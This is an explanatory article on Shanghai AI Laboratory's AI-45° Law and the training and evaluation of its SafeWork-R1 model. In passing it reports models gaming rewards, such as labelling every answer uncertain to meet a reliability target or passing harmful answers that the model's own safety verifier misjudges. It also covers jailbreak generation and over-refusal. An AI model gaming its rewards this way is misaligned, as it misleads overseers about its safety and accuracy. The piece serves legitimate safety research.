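# SafeWork-R1 and the AI-45° Law: Shanghai AI Laboratory's claim that safety and capability can grow together

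## The AI-45° Law, from a 2024 speech to a position paper

SafeWork-R1 is an AI model that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, published in July 2025. It takes in text and images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The laboratory made it by further training an existing model in a four-stage procedure called SafeLadder. In its technical report, *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory presents the model as evidence that safety and capability can rise together in a single training process. It calls this "coevolution", which can mean only that both improve or, more strongly, that each helps the other improve.

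SafeWork-R1 is based on a principle that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed in July 2024, a year before the model. Under this "AI-45° Law", the safety of AI should advance at the same rate as its capability, so that a graph of one against the other follows a line at 45 degrees.

### How developers train such a model

A developer builds a large language model by adjusting the numbers in a network until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. Most projects skip this expensive step and instead take an existing model, called the base model, train it further, and measure any gain against it. The base model for SafeWork-R1 is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The laboratory used the "Instruct" version, which Alibaba had already trained into an assistant that follows instructions.

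Further training mostly takes two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training procedure shifts the model towards answers that scored well. What the model learns depends on how its answers are scored. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and provides the scores. Scores can also come from a verifier, which is a model or a fixed rule that checks an answer for some property such as safety or factual accuracy.

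A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers can train this as well, and the laboratory emphasizes it. The laboratory objects that RLHF only teaches a model what people prefer, whereas SafeWork-R1 is supposed to work out for itself why a request might be dangerous.

Safety training has two well-known side effects. One is the safety tax, a loss of general ability. For example, a model may get worse at mathematics. The other is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. Over-refusal also makes safety hard to measure, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on a test that counts only harmful answers.

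### Zhou's speech in Shanghai

Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the laboratory in July 2020 at the World AI Conference, the city's annual AI gathering, according to *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020). MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, lists it in its *Profile* as one of the "New R&D Institutes", state-backed laboratories that do advanced AI research and have a growing role in governance. According to his Tsinghua University page, *Bowen Zhou*, Zhou worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017 and then at the online retailer JD.com until 2021, founded Frontis.ai, and became the laboratory's director in April 2024, though MERICS dates the appointment to July. By either date, the speech that introduced the AI-45° Law was among his first as director.

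Zhou gave the speech on 4 July 2024, the opening day of that year's conference. The fullest same-day account is *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'clever' and trustworthy"), by 郜, 叶 and colleagues (2024) in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News. Zhou began with the public's worries about leaked data, forgery and disinformation, bias, lost jobs and, at the extreme, the loss of human control familiar from films. He considered most of these risks still potential and traced them to a common cause, unbalanced development.

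He showed the imbalance on a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Capability was growing exponentially, while safety work, such as guardrails, evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), was scattered and tended to come after the fact. Zhou called the result "lame" (跛脚, as in limping) and blamed a gap in investment: safety research had fewer talented people, less computing power and a weaker commercial motive. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quoted him as saying that only 1 percent of investment went to "AI security". (Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.) The newspaper gave no source for the figure, so it is best read as a rough indication of scale.

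Zhou proposed that AI should develop roughly along the 45° line over the long run. Short departures are acceptable, but AI should not stay below the line for long, nor should it stay above the line for long, since that would hold back development and industrial use. *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (Barchart, 2024), a surviving copy of the conference organiser's closing press release, gives a slightly softer version in English, saying that AI should not remain "significantly" off the line for extended periods.

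Observers interpreted the speech differently. MERICS describes it as urging a shift of investment towards safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, summed it up in *AI Safety in China* (2025) as an endorsement of advancing capability and safety simultaneously. Both descriptions are fair, because Zhou asked for a technology that puts safety first but also set an upper limit on how far safety should run ahead of capability.

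### The December 2024 paper

Five months later, Zhou and three colleagues turned the speech into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which argues for a view without reporting an experiment. They repeat the speech's diagnosis and call AI whose capability has outrun its safety "crippled AI", the English counterpart of Zhou's "lame" development. Their remedy is to follow the 45° line, and, as in the speech, they accept temporary departures from it but not lasting ones.

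They then add two risk thresholds, a red line and a yellow line. The red line marks the boundary of catastrophic risk, which no system should cross. Yang and colleagues borrow its content from a statement that computer scientists from China and the West agreed on in Beijing in March 2024. Concordia AI lists the statement's five red lines as autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The yellow line is an earlier warning. A model that reaches it does not yet pose a catastrophic risk, but its developers should test it harder and strengthen its safeguards. As a hypothetical example, a model that can copy itself to a new server when a tester gives it the password might be at the yellow line for replication. If it can find the password and make the copy without help, it has reached the red line.

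Most of the paper concerns how to get closer to the 45° line. Zhou had already sketched the answer in July, calling it the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as a person across most tasks. The name is a tribute to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who sorted questions about cause and effect into three rungs. The lowest rung, association, involves only observation. A storm is more likely when the barometer is low, so P(storm | barometer low) is higher than usual. The second rung, intervention, involves acting. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm, so P(storm | do(barometer low)) is no higher than usual. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without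 it. Data that can answer a question on one rung are generally not enough to answer a question on a higher one.

Yang and colleagues match one layer of safety methods to each rung.

The approximate alignment layer corresponds to association and includes supervised fine-tuning. The model learns a statistical link between kinds of prompt and kinds of approved answer, and it may behave well as long as new prompts resemble those it was trained on.

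The intervenable layer comes next and corresponds to intervention. Its methods let people change something inside a system and observe the effect. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. A researcher who suspects that a component causes deceptive answers can switch it off and check whether the deception stops.

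In the reflectable layer, which corresponds to counterfactuals, the system examines its own conduct. Through what the paper calls value reflection, a model considers the consequences of its actions and keeps revising its understanding of what people value. SafeWork-R1, which emphasizes reasoning about danger before answering, is aimed at this layer.

On top of the ladder Yang and colleagues define five levels of trustworthiness for increasingly independent systems: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration.

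The link to Pearl is close to literal for mechanistic interpretability, because switching off a component is an intervention in Pearl's sense, but it is loose elsewhere. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Logogram, points out that the paper puts machine unlearning (training a model to lose some piece of knowledge or behaviour) in the first layer and RLHF in the second, although both often come down to fine-tuning a model away from unwanted behaviour. The essay also notes that some entries, including mechanistic interpretability, are research goals more than tools that can be used today, and concludes that the framework "essentially just gestures at some areas of research that could help". That seems right, as the ladder sorts research topics and does not rank methods by how well they work.

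The boundaries between layers are also vague enough that assessments of the field can change quickly. In July 2024 Zhou placed the field mostly in the first stage, with some attempts at the second. By December, according to the Logogram essay, the paper held that the state of the art already extended partly into the third because of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in the meantime.

### A norm without units

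The word "law" can mislead here. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, described something that was happening, and later data could have shown it to be wrong. The AI-45° Law describes what ought to happen. Zhou proposed it because actual development was, on his own account, nowhere near the line, so no record of lopsided progress counts against it. (The Chinese name, 平衡律, is closer to "rule of balance".)

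Evidence can still help show whether developers can follow the rule and how much capability they would lose by doing so. If every gain in safety greatly reduces capability, a loss known as the safety tax, then following the rule means accepting weaker models. If coevolution holds in the strong sense, following it sacrifices no capability and may even add some. The rule is compatible with both possibilities, and Yang and colleagues left validation to future work. SafeWork-R1 is meant to fill that gap.

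The paper gives no unit for either axis, however, so no one can place a model on the graph and check it against the line. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a later account from the state news agency, puts safety on the y-axis and performance on the x-axis but gives no units either. An angle of 45 degrees means that one step up in safety goes with one step up in performance, but without units the size of a step is undefined.

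Whether a model falls above or below the line can depend on the units used to plot its scores. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on a capability test and 40 of 50 on a safety test. In percentages, it scores 60 for capability and 80 for safety, which puts it above the line, and by Zhou's rule it is too cautious if it stays there. If the axes show the number of correct answers instead, the scores are 60 and 40, and the same model is below the line and "crippled".

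Looking at rates of progress does not help, although the rule's wording may lead readers to do so. Suppose a year later the model's successor answers 72 of the 100 capability questions and 48 of the 50 safety questions correctly.

| How progress is counted | Capability | Safety | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers | +12 | +8 | Safety lags |
| Percentage points | +12 | +16 | Safety leads |
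| Relative gain over the first score | 20% | 20% | Exactly 45° |
| Share of earlier errors removed | 30% | 80% | Safety far ahead |

Each row is a reasonable way to report progress. Researchers could agree to use percentages, but a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. If the test adds 50 harder safety questions and the first model answers 10 of them correctly, its safety score drops from 80 to 50 percent, back under the line. The score also depends on what counts as safety. The laboratory's report on SafeWork-R1 uses "safety" as an umbrella term that includes value alignment and trustworthiness.

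A second ambiguity would remain even with perfect units, because safety and capability can advance at equal rates without being on the 45° line. If a model's safety starts 20 points behind its capability and improves just as fast, it stays 20 points behind. If AI is as unbalanced as Zhou described, safety has to grow faster than capability, not at "the same rate", until it catches up.

The best reply to all this is that the line is a guide to priorities, so nobody needs to read coordinates off the graph. On this view, it serves to remind a laboratory or a ministry that safety deserves effort on the scale of capability, while the thresholds guide practical decisions. A red line can be applied without an exchange rate between safety and capability. For example, a tester can try to find out whether a model can replicate itself without help. The laboratory has taken this approach itself. *Frontier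 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI-45° Law as its guide and sorts frontier risks into red, yellow and green zones.

The reply mostly succeeds as a defence of the speech. If safety gets anywhere near 1 percent of investment, it will be behind capability on almost any sensible scale, and policymakers can act on that without agreeing on units.

It works less well for the upper half of Zhou's rule. The red and yellow lines mark danger, so a developer can use them to see that a model has too little safety for what it can do. No similar line marks the point at which a developer has done too much. A company that wanted to justify cutting its safety spending by saying it had risen above 45° could cite only the graph, and it could nearly always get the answer it wanted by choosing a suitable scale.

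The reply also does not cover the use of the line as an experimental result. Describing a chart of SafeWork-R1's scores over the course of training, the laboratory writes that "both safety and performance improve in tandem, achieving the AI-45° Law". Such a chart can show that both scores rose, which is coevolution in the weak sense and may be a real achievement for a training method. The angle of the rise, however, depends on which tests the laboratory picked and how it drew the axes.

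## How SafeWork-R1 was trained

SafeLadder relies mostly on reinforcement learning. The laboratory first built three verifiers to score safety, values and factual knowledge, then used those scores as rewards.

### The three verifiers

The safety verifier takes a request, with or without an image, and a response, and assigns the response to one of six classes. Three are safe: a refusal, an answer with a warning, and an answer to a request that carried no risk. The other three are unsafe responses, illogical responses and unnecessary refusals. Because unnecessary refusals have their own class, the laboratory can withhold reward from a model that refuses everything.

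To train the verifier, the laboratory produced 45,000 samples combining text and images, covering 10 risk categories and 400 subcategories. Existing models wrote the responses and people labelled them. The laboratory added public safety datasets, Chinese material and 20,000 ordinary harmless queries, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model related to SafeWork-R1's base model, on all of this data.

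*SafeWork-R1* reports that the verifier judged 94.0% of cases correctly on the public WildGuard test and 85.7% on the laboratory's own test set, where GPT-4.1, the best of nine other models, scored 77.9%. On SIUO ("Safe Inputs, Unsafe Output"), the verifier scored 88.6%, below eight of the nine other models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 98.2%. SIUO covers the cases where a verifier that can see images is most useful, in which an image and a text are each harmless but dangerous together. For example, a photo of a cliff edge might come with a question about where to stand for a better selfie.

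The gap may overstate the weakness, because the laboratory reports only accuracy for SIUO. A judge that tends to give one verdict can have high accuracy if that verdict is correct for most responses. Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, scores 96.4% on SIUO but only 67.9% on another public test, Ch3ef.

The value verifier labels a response "good" or "bad". Refusing a malicious prompt is not enough to earn a "good" label, as the response must also steer the conversation towards something constructive. Experts from the humanities and social sciences helped draw up more than 70 kinds of scenario, and GPT-4o wrote stories of conflicting values to fit them. Models and people then filtered 140,000 candidates down to about 80,000 samples. The laboratory trained the verifier from Qwen2.5-VL-72B with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The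 verifier can output an explanation of its verdict or just the probability it assigns to the word "good", which serves as a score.

The verifier's average accuracy is 88.2%, up from 73.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B without the training. The gain is about 25 points on the laboratory's own test questions but only 8 on public benchmarks. This suggests that the verifier learned the laboratory's standard more than it learned how to judge values in general. The laboratory filtered out questions that existing models answered correctly, which may explain part of the difference.

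The knowledge verifier is meant to penalize lucky guesses. A model that guesses on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time, and if only the final answer counts, training reinforces the faulty reasoning behind those lucky guesses. The laboratory collected about 120,000 questions from ten disciplines, kept those that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered inconsistently, and had three language models respond to them. It labelled each response as right or wrong and as certain or uncertain, estimating certainty from how consistent a model's answers were over repeated attempts. Only responses that were both right and certain served as good examples, so the verifier learned to give low scores to correct but uncertain answers as well as wrong ones.

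The knowledge verifier may penalise sound reasoning on types of problem that a model is just beginning to solve, because the model's answers to them are still inconsistent. On three public benchmarks, the verifier's 72-billion-parameter version gave the better of two answers the higher score 68.1% of the time on average, compared with 64.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

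### General ability first, then safety

SafeLadder begins with supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought, which trains the model to reason at length before reinforcement learning refines that reasoning. The laboratory took examples from public datasets in mathematics and logic and obtained many more by distillation, using reasoning written by stronger models as training data. Some of these models could process only text, so the laboratory first converted the key content of images into structured descriptions. It then removed wrong answers, cut repetitive steps and balanced the mix of reasoning styles.

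Distillation complicates comparisons with the base model. SafeWork-R1 may reason better partly because it was trained on stronger models' outputs, and that benefit would exist without any safety training.

The second stage, M³-RL (multimodal, multitask and multiobjective reinforcement learning), has two phases. The model first trains on general tasks alone, then on safety, values and general tasks together. The laboratory chose this order because it had observed that models become less safe when their training moves on to harder tasks. General tasks are harder because they need long chains of thought, while safety questions tend to be more straightforward. The laboratory also argues that a more capable model understands instructions better and can avoid unsafe responses in complicated situations.

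When safety fades, it is in conflict with capability, and the order of training is a way to manage that conflict. The argument about understanding supports coevolution in the strong sense, but only in the direction from capability to safety. Neither reason implies that safety training makes a model more capable.

The laboratory presents training general ability first as a lesson from experience. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COSMO-RL*, describe the same recipe under another name and test several variations, but none that drops or reverses that order. In their closest experiment, they varied the order of training on images and text and measured the effect on MSSBench, a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe situations. After training on both together, the model handled 86.5% of the safe situations and 55.3% of the unsafe ones correctly. Training on images first gave 98.2%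 and 23.3%, and training on text first gave 96.0% and 32.0%. Both sequences made the model much too permissive. Order can clearly affect safety, but whether general ability has to come first remains untested.

The training data for M³-RL also include jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The laboratory made them automatically by rewriting unsafe questions with synonyms, reordered words and new sentence structures. For questions with images, the laboratory used GPT-4o to identify the parts of the image relevant to the request.

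### The reward and the update rule

Each answer in M³-RL receives one total score:

Total reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task score

The weights w₁ to w₄ are of similar size, so that no part dominates. Ding and colleagues explain where each part comes from:

- **Visual focus:** Qwen2.5-VL-72B checks whether the response mentions the key elements of the image.
- **Helpfulness:** the same model scores how informative the response is and how well it handles risk.
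- **Format:** a fixed rule gives full marks if the reasoning appears exactly once between the required markers, and zero otherwise.
- **Task score:** the matching verifier scores safety, value and knowledge questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores general ones.

Much of the reward therefore comes from the model that SafeWork-R1 started as, which could leave that model's blind spots in place. The total is also a sum, so high marks elsewhere can offset a low safety score, though the helpfulness score reduces this risk by penalising unsafe completions too.

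Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the reward. Without the helpfulness score, correct handling of safe situations on MSSBench rose from 86.5% to 94.2%, while correct handling of unsafe ones fell from 55.3% to 44.0%. Without the visual focus reward, the figures were 89.2% and 38.5%, which suggests a more permissive model, although Ding and colleagues interpret the result as overcaution. Removing both did make the model more cautious, with 69.8% of safe situations and 71.0% of unsafe ones handled correctly. The average of the two figures was 70.9% with both rewards and 70.4% with neither, so on this test the two rewards mainly shifted the balance between refusing too much and refusing too little.

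A reward still has to be turned into changes in the model. For this the laboratory used CPGD (clipped policy gradient optimisation with policy drift), which some of its researchers had introduced two months earlier. In simplified notation, training maximises the average over prompts and sampled answers of

min(A × ln r, A × clip(ln r)) − α × KL(old, new)

The advantage, A, is the answer's reward minus the average reward for answers to the same prompt, so it is positive for above-average answers. The ratio r is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Maximising A × ln r makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

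The clip keeps ln r between ln(1 − ε) and ln(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good answer had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds no more gain from that answer. For a bad answer that also started at 10%, lowering the probability stops adding gain at 8%. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two terms, a bad answer still gets its full correction if it has become more likely.

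The last term, the policy drift, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the updated model's answers have moved from the previous version's. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and α sets how heavily the objective penalises movement.

Older methods, including GRPO, multiply the advantage by r itself. If a bad answer has become five times as likely, the correction is five times as strong, and such large variations can make training collapse. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics problems. GRPO and two similar methods collapsed partway through, while CPGD stayed stable. In a shorter run, CPGD finished 11% above the base model on average across six benchmarks, compared with 6% for GRPO.

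Most of CPGD's benefit came from clipping. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the model's answers shrank to almost nothing, sometimes just the marker that opens the reasoning, because such answers still earned the format reward. Removing the drift term did not change the average score. These experiments support CPGD as a stable way to train on mathematics, but they did not involve safety.

### Shorter reasoning

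The third stage, Safe-and-Efficient RL, teaches the model to think more briefly. The laboratory's motto for this stage is "the more one talks, the more one is likely to make mistakes". The laboratory had noticed that a reasoning model often writes out sensitive material in its chain of thought before giving a safe final answer.

The method, CALE (conditional advantage for length-based estimation), samples several answers to a question and splits them by length into a shorter and a longer half. It then adds ½ × α × the average reward of the longer half to the advantage of each answer in the shorter half, and subtracts ½ × α × the answer's own reward from the advantage of each answer in the longer half. The weight α here is unrelated to the α in CPGD.

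The laboratory set α to 0.05. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a group of two long right answers, one short right answer and one short wrong answer has an average reward of 0.75.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage before | Length adjustment | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 1 | +0.25 | +0.025 | +0.275 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | −0.75 | +0.025 | −0.725 |
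| Long, right | 1 | +0.25 | −0.025 | +0.225 |
| Long, right | 1 | +0.25 | −0.025 | +0.225 |

Even the wrong answer gets the small bonus for being short, but it remains far below the others, so correctness still dominates. Length matters most on questions the model has already mastered. If all four answers were right, they would all start from an advantage of zero, and length would be the only thing separating them. (The laboratory also takes up to a tenth off the reward for a right answer as it gets longer, which the example leaves out.)

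Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) generalise the method in *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models*. They found that doubling the adjustment, to a still small weight equivalent to α = 0.1, shortened answers substantially with little loss of performance.

The laboratory applied CALE only to general questions. For safety and value questions, it used ordinary GRPO with rewards from the verifiers. If the model's reasoning about dangerous requests also became shorter, that change must have carried over from training on other material.

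### Searching and stating confidence

In the final stage, Deliberative Search RL, the model learns to look things up. At each step it can think, search or read a source, and it updates a confidence score as it goes. *Deliberative Searcher* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in more detail. Confidence runs from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as certain. An answer counts as reliable if it is right and certain, or wrong and uncertain.

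Training rewards correct answers, subject to the constraint that at least 90% of answers should be reliable. A weight, λ, sets how much reliability adds to the reward, and it changes after every update:

new λ = old λ × exp(β × (0.9 − reliability))

Yin and colleagues started λ at 0.01 and set β, which controls how fast λ changes, to 0.1. If reliability stays at 0.6, λ grows by about 3% per update and reaches roughly 0.2 after a hundred updates. Once reliability passes 0.9, λ shrinks.

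The adaptive weight helps prevent the model from gaming the reward. A model that gets only 35% of questions right can be reliable 65% of the time by labelling every answer uncertain. When Yin and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model soon labelled nearly every answer uncertain. With the adaptive weight, it began to do the same but recovered, and its accuracy ended about 10 percent higher. This is probably because labelling every answer uncertain can't satisfy the 90% constraint unless the model is wrong at least nine times in ten, so the pressure to distinguish good answers from bad ones keeps growing. The constraint is still only a target, since λ can rise indefinitely without the model ever meeting it.

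Two features of this stage affect what can be concluded from its results. Yin and colleagues drew the training questions for that experiment from the same five benchmarks they used for testing. Their reward also covers format, correctness and reliability but not safety or values. The laboratory had observed safety fading when harder tasks followed safety training, so a final stage without a safety reward could bring that problem back.

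### Additions at answering time

The laboratory added two methods that work while the model is answering and leave its training unchanged. One uses separate value models to score possible continuations of a response for safety, values and knowledge. A small gating module weights the scores to suit the request, and the method selects the continuation with the highest weighted total.

For a dangerous request, the weights might be 0.8 for safety and 0.1 each for values and knowledge. A refusal with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, in the same order, then gets 0.83, while a detailed answer with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 gets 0.28. If the gating module misclassified the request as a factual question and put the 0.8 on knowledge, the detailed answer would get 0.77 and the refusal 0.41. The method therefore depends heavily on the module classifying dangerous requests correctly.

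On internal test sets, this guidance raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8 and the value score from 96.2 to 97.5. The knowledge score rose only from 74.7 to 75.6, although accuracy under a fixed rule improved from 49.2% to 54.3%. The laboratory suggests that safe responses to dangerous requests tend to look alike, so they are easier to recognise from their opening words than good factual answers are. The laboratory's own verifiers produced the safety and value scores, so an independent judge might find a smaller gain.

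The other method lets users edit the chain of thought directly, as with tracked changes in a word processor. Software locates the edits, a small language model condenses the corrected reasoning into a hint, and SafeWork-R1 retries the original question with that hint. On 630 school-level science questions, 97.1% of answers were right within one round of editing, compared with 94.3% when users corrected the model through conversation. The evidence covers factual mistakes, and users have to know enough to fix them.

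### The sister models and the public weights

Of the three sister models, only the smallest, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, clearly went through all four stages of SafeLadder. The version of InternVL3-78B received the fine-tuning and M³-RL. The version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a text-only model, skipped the fine-tuning because its developers had already trained it on distilled reasoning, and it received M³-RL and Safe-and-Efficient RL. The laboratory also includes a DeepSeek version in its search tests, so it may have given that model some search training.

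AI45Research, a safety group within the laboratory, has published SafeWork-R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The model card for *SafeWork-R1* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the weights, including commercially. Alibaba's terms for the base model may also apply to anyone building on SafeWork-R1. The card links to all three sister models. AI45Research has also released the safety verifier, under the name *SafeWork-RM-Safety-7B* and the same licence, so outsiders can examine one of the main sources of the reward as well as the model it helped to train.

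## What the July 2025 report measured, and what the numbers support

The laboratory compared SafeWork-R1 with its base model and with four commercial models available in mid-2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all four, so the comparison with the base model now matters more than SafeWork-R1's ranking against the commercial models.

### The benchmarks and the scores

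MM-SafetyBench combines harmful requests with images. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) showed that an image related to the request can get a model to answer something it would refuse if the image were irrelevant.

MSSBench tests whether a model notices when the setting makes an ordinary request dangerous. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who shares a photo and asks how to practise running. The model should help if the photo shows a clean walkway, but warn the user if it shows the edge of a cliff. The laboratory used the benchmark's 1,200 chat cases, half safe and half unsafe. A model that helps in every case scores 50%, and most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested did little better.

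SIUO tests combinations of images and texts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. XSTest-Safe measures over-refusal, and a high score means few refusals. FLAMES is a set of adversarial Chinese prompts about values, and the score is the share of answers that an automatic scorer rates completely harmless. M³oralBench has three tasks on moral questions with images. For general ability, the laboratory used five benchmarks covering expert knowledge, visual mathematics, olympiad problems, advanced science and Chinese exam questions.

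| Benchmark | Base model | SafeWork-R1 | Best rival, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 70.4 | 92.0 | 82.1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| MSSBench | 53.8 | 74.8 | 70.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| SIUO | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 (GPT-4.1) |
| XSTest-Safe | 91.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| FLAMES | 39.1 | 65.3 | 38.1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| M³oralBench (mean of three tasks) | 60.7 | 64.5 | 74.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
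| General ability (mean of five) | 61.2 | 68.9 | 84.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

SafeWork-R1 beat its base model on every row. The XSTest-Safe result counts against the simplest explanation for the other safety gains, that the model just learned to refuse more.

The largest gain is 52 points, on SIUO. Automatic judges make mistakes on this benchmark. In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), GPT-4V's safety verdicts matched human ones 82% of the time, and *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) reports about 85% agreement between a newer judge and humans. Such errors are unlikely to explain a 52-point rise, but they could easily explain the 2.4-point gap between SafeWork-R1 and GPT-4.1. SIUO also has a score for how useful answers are, but the laboratory published only the safety score.

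Barrios and Barrios (2026) later found, in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, that MSSBench's unsafe photos tend to be larger than its safe ones because the two sets came from different sources. A rule based only on image size classifies 82.3% of the chat cases correctly, compared with 74.8% for SafeWork-R1. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the rule outputs a label while the laboratory scored written answers. Barrios and Barrios did not test SafeWork-R1, and there is no evidence that it exploited image size. When they padded all the images to the same size, the two models that had been best at ranking the scenes by risk did almost as well as before. Still, a good MSSBench score is weaker evidence that a model understands a scene than it seemed in 2025.

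Another problem with MSSBench probably lowered SafeWork-R1's score. According to *Think in Safety* (2025), the standard scoring marks some helpful answers to safe questions as wrong because they also mention risks. SafeWork-R1 adds a lot of warnings to its answers.

Some of the benchmarks have ties to the project. MM-SafetyBench shares an author with *SafeWork-R1*, FLAMES shares at least two, and SIUO lists Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation. These ties matter little for MM-SafetyBench and SIUO, since the model also improved on MSSBench and XSTest-Safe, which have none.

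The FLAMES result needs more caution. The laboratory had tested its value verifier on FLAMES data, where the verifier was right 95% of the time, against 67% for the base model. The verifier that rewarded SafeWork-R1 therefore applied nearly the same standard as the benchmark. The benchmark's own scorer is less accurate, matching human labels 79.5% of the time, according to *Flames* (2023). On M³oralBench, where the verifier had learned less, SafeWork-R1 gained only 4 points on average and scored below all four commercial models. Its score on the response task fell from 75.7 to 70.9.

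### What "46.54%" means

The laboratory's headline claim is an average improvement of 46.54% on safety-related benchmarks. This can only be a relative gain, meaning the improvement as a percentage of the starting score, because the average rise over the six safety and value benchmarks is about 22 percentage points, and only SIUO rose by more than 27.

The laboratory does not give its formula. Dividing each gain by the base model's score produces these results:

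| Benchmark | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| SIUO | 52.3 | 137% |
| FLAMES | 26.2 | 67% |
| MSSBench | 21.0 | 39% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 21.6 | 31% |
| XSTest-Safe | 8.0 | 9% |
| M³oralBench | 3.8 | 6% |
| Average | 22.2 | 48% |

The average is close to 46.54% but not equal to it, so the laboratory probably used a similar calculation. SIUO accounts for nearly half of the total, and without it the average relative gain would be 30%. Relative gains give the most weight to tests on which the base model did badly. The relative gain on XSTest-Safe could not have exceeded 10%, even with a perfect score, because the base model started at 91.2.

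The laboratory also reports an average relative gain of 13.45% on seven general benchmarks. These are the five in the first table plus IFEval and MM-IFEval, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. On IFEval the score fell from 86.3 to 74.9, so the failure rate nearly doubled, from 13.7% to 25.1%. The loss of 11.4 points is larger than the gain on any of the five benchmarks in the first table except olympiad problems, where the model gained 19.5 points. The laboratory's description of this as "no significant drop" is therefore hard to accept. The results tables have no entry for MM-IFEval, where the score would have had to rise by about 27% for the seven to average 13.45%.

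The claim that safety came "without compromising general capabilities" is therefore too broad. SafeWork-R1 became better at hard reasoning problems but worse at following precise instructions. The safety training might have caused this decline, or it might come from training on long chains of thought, which can make a model miss details in the request.

### 45 degrees or 73?

The laboratory describes the model's progress during training as "a striking 45° balance rate". Its final scores imply a much steeper line. Between the base model and SafeWork-R1, the average of the four safety benchmarks (the first four in the table of scores) rose by 25.8 points and the average of the five general ones by 7.7, so the angle is

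arctan(25.8 ÷ 7.7) ≈ 73°

The headline percentages, 46.54 and 13.45, give almost the same angle.

The base model averaged 63.4 on safety and 61.2 on general ability, which put it slightly above the 45° line. SafeWork-R1 ended at 89.2 and 68.9, about 20 points above the line. Taken literally, the training moved the model away from the line and towards what Zhou considered excessive caution. A model that starts below the line has to climb steeply to reach it, and *R²AI* (2025), a later paper that builds on the AI-45° Law, repeats that temporary deviations are tolerable. That defence does not fit these scores, because the base model was already above the line.

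Hardly anyone would draw that conclusion from axes without units, but the laboratory's claim of a 45° balance has the same weakness.

### Attacks, searches and human users

The laboratory also tested the model against about 30 known jailbreak methods, automated attacks and multi-turn conversations designed to wear down its safeguards. In those conversations, 90.2% of SafeWork-R1's responses counted as harmless, compared with 60.6% for the base model and 81.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In single-turn attacks, SafeWork-R1 and Claude scored almost the same, at 95.4% and 95.7%.

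The laboratory scored these tests with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. A model trained this way learns to write answers that the verifier rates as safe, including harmful ones that it rates incorrectly, whereas other companies' models were not trained on the verifier's scores. The laboratory's researchers found signs of this problem when they read some of the conversations. SafeWork-R1 tended to add more warnings, and when its answers contained harmful content, the verifier's scores did not reflect how harmful they were.

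The laboratory does not say how often this happened. SafeWork-R1's multi-turn lead over Claude would disappear if about one in ten of its answers that the verifier passed were harmful, assuming the verifier judged Claude correctly. Its lead over the base model would disappear only if the share were about one in three. The results therefore support an improvement over the base model fairly well, but they do not reliably establish the ranking against Claude.

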